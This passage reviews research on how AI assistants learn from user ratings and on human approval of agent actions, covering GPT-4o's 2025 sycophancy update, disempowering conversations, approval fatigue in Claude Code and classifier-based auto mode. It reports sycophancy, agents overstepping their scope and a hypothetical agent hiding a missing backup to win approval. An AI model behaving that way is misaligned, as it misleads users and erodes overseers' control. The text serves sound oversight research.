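Real users rate almost none of the replies they get, whereas the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment rated every one. Companies therefore also look for signs of approval or annoyance in what people type next. The logs of these conversations record ordinary people bringing their own problems to an assistant, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But the company that runs the assistant usually decides who may study the logs and what they may publish.

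### How seldom people rate an answer

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work on Tencent's AI assistant Yuanbao, sampled 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant for *UXBench*. They found 65 clicks on the "dislike" button, a rate of 0.16 per cent. They also searched the sessions for less direct signs of dissatisfaction.

| Sign of dissatisfaction | Number found |
|---|---:|
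| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Moving on too fast to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
| Clicking "dislike" | 65 |

Software found repeated and rephrased requests by comparing each message with the one before it, and found complaints and dismissals by searching for typical phrases. It counted an answer as skimmed if the user replied within 30 seconds and too soon to have read an answer of that length. A language model then checked the matches. Some errors probably remain, since a person may repeat a request for a poem because they liked the first one and want another. All the users had agreed to share their logs, so they may be more eager than most to give feedback.

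Software developers at Google gave ratings almost as rarely. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used Cider Chat, an assistant built into one of the company's internal programming tools. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6 per cent.

Nam and colleagues instead used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up message. It labelled about 7 per cent of all messages as negative and 1 per cent as positive, so tone provided a signal about 13 times as often as the buttons did. At first it labelled pasted error reports as anger, so the researchers had to add a step to separate them from the developer's own words. In a hand-checked sample, 75 per cent of the final labels matched human judgement.

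Tone shows how someone feels about an answer, not whether the answer is right. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be happy with code that contains a subtle mistake, or annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand. Tone also only weakly predicted whether developers kept using the tool. Those who wrote more positively in one four-week period were slightly more likely to return in the next, with a correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

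Other behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, consider someone who reads an AI-written summary above their search results, then opens one of the pages below and stays for more than 30 seconds. Search companies have traditionally taken a long visit as a good sign. After an AI summary, it may mean the summary failed to answer the question or made the reader curious to learn more.

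### When AI judges fill the gap

A company could ask a language model to guess how users felt about the answers they didn't rate. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 2,000 answers, of which half had pleased the user and half had not. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3 per cent of the time. It recognised 89.1 per cent of the answers that had pleased users but only 61.5 per cent of those that had displeased them. All 26 models were worse at recognising the answers that had displeased users, and DeepSeek V3 recognised only 11.6 per cent of them.

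A developer who used such judges in place of ratings would therefore tend to overestimate how satisfied people were. Hong and colleagues reduced the problem by training a judge on about 17,000 answers that users had explicitly rated. It recognised 72.4 per cent of the disliked answers and was right 77.2 per cent of the time overall. Response bias remains, however, because the training ratings came only from people who click the buttons.

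Users who complained seldom got a better answer in the same conversation. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83 per cent of the conversations ended right after a poor reply to the complaint. A developer may still learn from these complaints later.

### Learning from what users say next

Users can explain in a follow-up message what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't let them do. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether this detail improves a model. They used two public collections of conversations. WildChat came from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS came from people who were mostly trying out and comparing models. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

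The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests where the user had objected to the original answer. In one version, they gave it only the request, and in the other they added the original answer and the user's objection. They trained two small models on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written for testing, and on WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users. The scores below are for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with training data from WildChat, and higher scores are better.

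| Training data | Short questions | Complex requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers where the user had objected | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that also used the objection | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the objections gave the best result on short questions in three of four comparisons across both models and both collections. On complex requests, it did worse than the other two kinds of new answer every time.

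Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex requests already spelled out what the user wanted, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow written ones less closely. If so, such training could weaken written instructions, one of the most direct controls people have. Ruth would not want an assistant better at guessing her taste in letters but less strict about waiting for her approval.

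Errors in finding the feedback may also have contributed. When Liu and colleagues tested their automatic detector on the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

In the LMSYS conversations, many users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused, often to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers that should have been refusals. Liu and colleagues also tried training on whether feedback was positive or negative, using the same method as Williams and colleagues. This lowered Vicuna-7B's score on complex requests from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

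### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company with enough users can collect many ratings even if few users rate answers. In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering questions such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data.

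OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that a candid reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The candid reply still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

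OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so the company was judging the update partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win.

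Some of OpenAI's expert testers found the updated model's behaviour "slightly off". They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

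The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users helped get the flattering model withdrawn by complaining about it after its full release. The training was designed for users to influence the model through their clicks, but those clicks had helped produce the flattery and helped the model pass the A/B test. In an open complaint, users can describe a problem that the company hasn't thought to measure, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

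OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose between several default personalities and look for ways to include broader, democratic feedback. In the later post, it said it would also test for sycophancy before releases, let volunteers try some models early and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

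OpenAI made these promises within days of withdrawing the update, so the posts are not evidence that the new checks work. Its public survey of August 2025 is consistent with the promise of broader feedback, but did not test whether the models had become less sycophantic. The best evidence for the promise about blocking releases would be a case in which testers objected to a model that users liked, and OpenAI held it back for that reason.

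OpenAI wrote both posts itself and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or the results of training without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

### Why Meta's engineers don't optimise thumbs-ups directly

Engineers at Meta cite OpenAI's experience when they explain how they use ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The engineers wanted people to chat with the characters more often and for longer. In seven-day tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on their predecessors by these measures.

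The engineers trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions largely agreed with a separate reward model based on trained annotators' judgements. But Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

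| Problem | What happens | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer | To give long answers instead of asking |
| End-of-conversation bias | Thumbs-ups cluster around goodbyes and thanks | To flatter |
| Uneven ratios | Some kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive ratings from others | To recognise the kind of chat instead of good replies |
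| Context | Users' earlier mood affects the prediction | To rely on that mood instead of the quality of the latest reply |

The delayed feedback matters most for control. If an assistant asked Ruth whether she wanted to keep her tenant, the question would help her get the letter she wanted, but she would probably save her thumbs-up for the letter itself. A system that learned from her clicks could learn not to ask. Naive training on ratings can therefore remove the incentive that assistance games give a machine to ask such questions.

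Nie and colleagues still use the predictions, but more cautiously. For each message in a sample of real conversations, a model writes several replies. The engineers rank the replies using the annotator-based reward model, with the predicted reactions as additional scores. If the best reply scores high enough, they add it to the training data. The predicted reactions can therefore influence which of these replies the model learns from, but the model doesn't keep searching for new ways to raise the predicted scores.

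A reward model trained on conversations with users preferred version 12's replies to those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. When users tried version 12, the number of people who chatted barely changed and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9 per cent, although that drop may have been due to chance. The engineers concluded that they had trained the model to a point where its reward model was unreliable, and they now treat a preference of more than 65 per cent as a warning.

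Correcting the reward doesn't remove every bad habit. In one experiment, engineers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

These safeguards protect the company's measure of engagement. By that measure, a user who wants to spend less time talking to an AI character, and does so, counts as a failure. But the project also made the characters easier to steer. Annotators marked replies that broke a character's instructions and rewrote some of those replies. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent, as judged by a language model. Users write these instructions when they create a character, so they gained some control. That gain came more from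 paid annotators' corrections than from other users' thumbs-ups.

### Conversations that could disempower people

While OpenAI and Meta mainly looked at how feedback affected their models, Sharma and colleagues studied what happened to people using an assistant. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values.

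This definition concerns how a person fares in a particular situation, not how many skills or resources they have. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS. A person can also be disempowered even when they have a "send" button. Ruth could have stopped her letter, but if the letter went against something she valued more than winning the argument, she was still disempowered.

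A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a visit to a doctor, who controls what the patient can be prescribed and much of what they know about their illness. This control harms the patient's autonomy only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe |
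|---|---|
| Distorted reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted reality was the most common kind, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. These rates are low, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted reality.

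The risk was much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

Users usually played an active part. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them or exactly what to write, and they mostly accepted the answer. The assistant distorted users' view of reality more often by agreeing with what they already suspected than by inventing facts. In some of the severe cases, it answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built a larger theory on each reply.

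Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of that belief. Most still held it when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain about the assistant.

The exact rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They report that the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's in more than 95 per cent of cases, but by that standard, calling a moderate case severe counts as agreement. False alarms are also a problem, as with the detector of robot errors. If the model had wrongly graded one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would have produced about 750 of the roughly 1,140 cases of severe potential for distorted reality. The first filter made the opposite error, dropping about a tenth of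 the conversations that should have gone on to the larger model.

### How people rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This pattern held for all three kinds of potential and was consistent across topics.

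Ratings differed more when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-ups than average, but those in which users had made judgements or taken actions against their own values got far fewer.

That contrast suggests that people rate an assistant badly when they notice the harm. But part of the contrast arises because the method relies on people voicing their regret, and someone who has just told an assistant that it made them do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The lower ratings therefore don't show that ratings would catch later regret like Ruth's.

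The higher ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer to the same message. People who share something personal may be more grateful for any reply, while people who ask for computer code may click mainly when it fails. The pattern held across topics, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but users can also differ within a topic. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so a user may have liked everything except the part the classifier flagged.

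A randomised experiment could show whether the answers themselves affect people's ratings, by giving similar users different kinds of answer. Cheng and colleagues did this in controlled studies of sycophancy, and people rated the flattering answers higher. Their result makes it more plausible that users in the Claude data were responding to the answers themselves, though flattery is only one of the things that Sharma and colleagues counted.

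The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems. They may also have rated fewer technical conversations as the models made fewer basic mistakes, which would have left a larger share of personal ones in the data.

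Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations, because Anthropic has to protect its users' privacy. But the researchers published their instructions to the models that graded the conversations, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants. Anthropic staff led the study and Anthropic's models did the grading, which could bias the results in the company's favour, although the main findings don't flatter it. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they could not see whether someone came to depend on Claude over several months or found it useful and moved on.

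### A test of a preference model

If users reward disempowering answers, a model trained on human preferences might reward them too. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could be disempowering, then kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply.

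For each of these prompts, the researchers collected 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger groups of them. If the model tended to score disempowering answers higher than others, it would have chosen them more often as the groups grew, and less often if it tended to score them lower. The share of disempowering answers among those it chose hardly changed.

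For comparison, the researchers used one selector that always avoided disempowering answers when it could and another that always chose them. Both had a clear effect, so the groups contained enough variety that the preference model could have made a difference. But grading errors could have hidden a small effect. Some answers got different grades for no apparent reason, and others that gave the same advice were graded differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

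The neutral result is better than the users' ratings would suggest. Anthropic's preference model learned from more than user approval, which may have offset some of the users' preference for disempowering answers. But the prompts were artificial, and a preference model that neither rewards nor penalizes disempowerment doesn't protect against it. To discourage such answers in training, Anthropic would also have to reward something else, such as helping users work out their own values before giving them a verdict.

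### Whether people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may be high because people have a robust desire to defer. Someone who asks an assistant to write a difficult message may know exactly what they are giving up and be glad to do so. People hire lawyers and accountants for similar reasons. The definition of disempowerment does not treat deference as a harm in itself. A company that forced such users to reflect on their values before its assistant would draft a text message would be overriding their choice.

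This explanation works better for decisions than for beliefs. Someone who leaves a factual question to an assistant normally wants a true answer. If they come away falsely believing their neighbours are spying on them, their approval of the conversation doesn't mean they agreed to be misled. So a wish to defer doesn't easily explain the high ratings for conversations in which people adopted false beliefs.

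When users leave decisions to an assistant, their ratings don't show whether they chose to delegate or drifted into it. Telling the difference would require knowing whether they understood what they were handing over, could take it back and still approved after seeing the consequences. Sharma and colleagues suggest interviewing users, following them across several conversations and having assistants check in with them from time to time.

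Before drafting the letter, an assistant could also ask Ruth whether she wants it to decide how firm to be or to show her two or three approaches. If she regularly let it decide, and a month later still stood by the letters she had sent, her thumbs-ups would be much better evidence that she wanted to delegate.

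## Studies of people who approve or override AI decisions

Ruth's "send" button gave her an approval step, in which software shows a proposed action and waits for a person to accept, edit or refuse it. Editing matters because a yes or no may not be enough. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a user to confirm an action or let the user change its details first.

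Approval looks like a stronger form of control than a rating, a sensor or a survey, because the person decides on a specific action before it happens, with no reward model or company weighting in between. But of the four conditions of control, approval directly provides only causal power. The person still needs the knowledge, self-control and will to use that power well. A refusal also works only if the agent obeys it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

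### Automation bias and the irony of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also prone to anchoring, where seeing an answer before forming their own pulls their judgement towards it. Ruth read a firm refusal before she had thought about what to offer the tenant, so she may never have considered giving back part of the rent.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the routine work of running a plant and leave people to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong. Those people get out of practice, even though they have to handle the unusual situations that need the most skill. If an operator used to step in 250 times a year and a new system is fifty times more reliable, she gets only five chances a year to practise.

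People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval button has the same weakness, because people can click it without checking what they are approving.

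### Whether review improves decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI at the task and reduced it when the AI was better. People and AI together would do better than either alone if people corrected the AI's mistakes and didn't override its good decisions.

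Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right, and its reviewer would get 80 right by herself. If she corrects five of the AI's ten mistakes but also overturns eight of its correct decisions, the pair gets 87 right, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would.

The same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in October 2026. They used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI, extract the results and combine them. This produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people working with AI did better.

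| People working with AI, compared with | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Almost none of the experiments appear in both analyses, so the similar pattern is not just the result of counting the same evidence twice. The apparent worsening from −0.23 to −0.35 could be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap widely. Only 171 of the newer comparisons included how the AI performed on its own, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

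People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence, but Ruth might add more by deciding how to treat the tenant and letting the assistant write the letter than by checking a finished one.

These averages are a poor guide to who should decide. The researchers in each experiment chose what counted as success, but in Ruth's case a letter is right partly because it does what she wants. If she offers the tenant a discount that a scoring system would count as a mistake, she lowers the score by exercising control.

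### Making people think first

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people less likely to accept bad advice from AI. They asked 199 people which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, and a simulated AI offered suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting or clicking to ask for them.

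People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they faced these obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing. The obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that picked its approval screen by asking users which they liked would therefore tend to pick one that lets more mistakes through.

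### Whether routine use wears down skill

A 2025 study of colonoscopies is the best-known evidence that experts get worse at a task after using AI for it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced.

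The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145.

Critics pointed out that other things had changed besides the software. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study also lacked a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Such a group might have shown whether detection fell for other reasons.

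Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have become used to the highlighting and searched less carefully when it was off, rather than lost any skill. That habit would still harm patients, but it might disappear after a few days without the software, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by switching the software off for several weeks and measuring how quickly detection recovered.

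### How often people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide most of the field data on approval, because they may ask a developer for permission dozens of times a day before running a command or changing a file. People who get so many requests can develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 per cent of its requests. The figure was 97 per cent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

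An approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 1 per cent of them are harmful, a reviewer who correctly judges every request will approve 99 per cent of them, almost the same share as someone who approves everything without reading it.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
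| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99 |
| Catches most harmful requests but is overcautious | 8 | 22 | 97 |
| Refuses 3 per cent at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The overcautious reviewer and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate, and the perfect reviewer looks more careless than either because their rate is higher. Anthropic notes that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented. This suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, but plans may also need changing more often.

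Planting a harmful request avoids the problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

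The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so developers at work might do better. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low at the beginning and end of a session. The decline fits approval fatigue, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were less careful than the others from the start.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic used these results to support auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. In August the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

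The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the sessions, and Anthropic was assessing a product it sells.

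In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A classifier can also protect a person's files but miss an action that goes against what they intended. Auto mode mainly checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and compares them with what the user asked for. Ruth never typed that she wanted to keep her tenant, so a similar check on her outgoing mail could let the letter through.

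### What changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.

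Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That would be a reasonable way to supervise, much as a manager doesn't approve every sentence an employee writes.

The data supports part of this reading, since users who had stopped paying attention altogether would not interrupt more often. But someone who has switched off approvals has no other way to stop the agent midway, so interruptions could rise even if users were watching less closely than before. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how often people interrupted in time to prevent harm. A study could measure that by planting a dangerous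 action in sessions without approvals.

Timing matters more for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A developer can usually restore a file an agent has just changed, but Ruth can't unsend a letter, so for her, watching and interrupting would be a poor substitute for approving letters before they are sent.

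People who review finished code written by AI also approve it more often as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

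Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than justified trust, because people with good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but still inspect it just as thoroughly. But comments are a weak measure of inspection, because even a reviewer who reads every line will find less to comment on if the code is better. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that it may have improved.

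### Why people approve without looking

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of a fast tool.

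About three-quarters of participants said they checked a request more carefully when it would let an agent write or delete something or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible use of limited attention, provided the request makes clear what the agent is about to do.

Requiring users to approve an AI agent's actions often doesn't keep them in control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped. For example, a developer who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever code is inside it.

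Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review agents' actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

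Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve several risky types of action without checking them. The survey sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported, which may understate how often people approve prompts without reading them.

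An experiment with a personal assistant is closer to Ruth's situation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants' goals required, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

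Salerno and colleagues report that, in a study of 113 people, those who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was in the middle of its work. People then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. An assistant's offer to look at a bank account may seem helpful at that moment, even to someone who would have refused it in the abstract.

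### From careless approvals to training

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears people down, and that their careless approvals may then make later agents harder to supervise. The evidence is stronger for some of the argument's five steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using AI agents weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires | Contested for doctors; mostly early findings and people's own reports for other work |
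| People then approve with less scrutiny | Fairly strong within a long session, suggestive over months |
| Developers treat approvals as a sign of success | Established for ratings, but only a possibility for approvals of agents' actions |
| Systems learn to win approval instead of acting well | Shown in experiments with ratings and judgements of answers |
| Their outputs weaken people's scrutiny further | No direct test over time |

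To support the first step, Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence does not show that the writers became worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

The effects of users' approvals depend largely on whether developers use them in training. OpenAI has trained on thumbs-ups, and developers also evaluate agents by how often users reject their work. Salerno and colleagues describe one system that learns from developers' decisions when a coding agent should ask for input, and another that uses past decisions to predict which data a person would let an agent access. If someone approved fifty letters without reading them, a system like the first might learn to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue.

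Training on approvals could also change how an agent words its requests. Suppose 90 of 100 users approve a deletion when the agent mentions that the files have no backup, and 98 approve the same deletion when it says only that it will clean up old files. An agent trained to maximise approvals would learn to stop mentioning the missing backup. If users approved everything, training would favour neither description, so the risk is greatest when users pay some attention but the wording can draw it away from the danger.

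Attackers could exploit the same weakness without any training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire users with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to break this cycle. An approval screen could ask users to record their own decision before they see the agent's, much as Buçinca and colleagues did. Employers could rotate people between supervising agents and doing the work themselves, and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from saying yes quickly. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training.

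Anthropic's experiment suggests that planted errors can measure attention, but it did not test whether people become more careful once they know errors are being planted. There is no comparable evidence here for rotation or separate roles. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews.

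Ruth works alone, so she can't rotate with anyone. But with her agreement, her provider could occasionally show her a draft with the wrong rent and block it from being sent. If she caught nine in ten of these drafts in the morning but two in ten after five o'clock, she might stop approving letters in the evening. The provider could also ignore her evening approvals when training the assistant. This would follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people supervise.

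One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt somewhat, but it doesn't show that they adapt enough.

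Others think better explanations and records of agents' actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. The evidence is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but the gain was measured against working alone and doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

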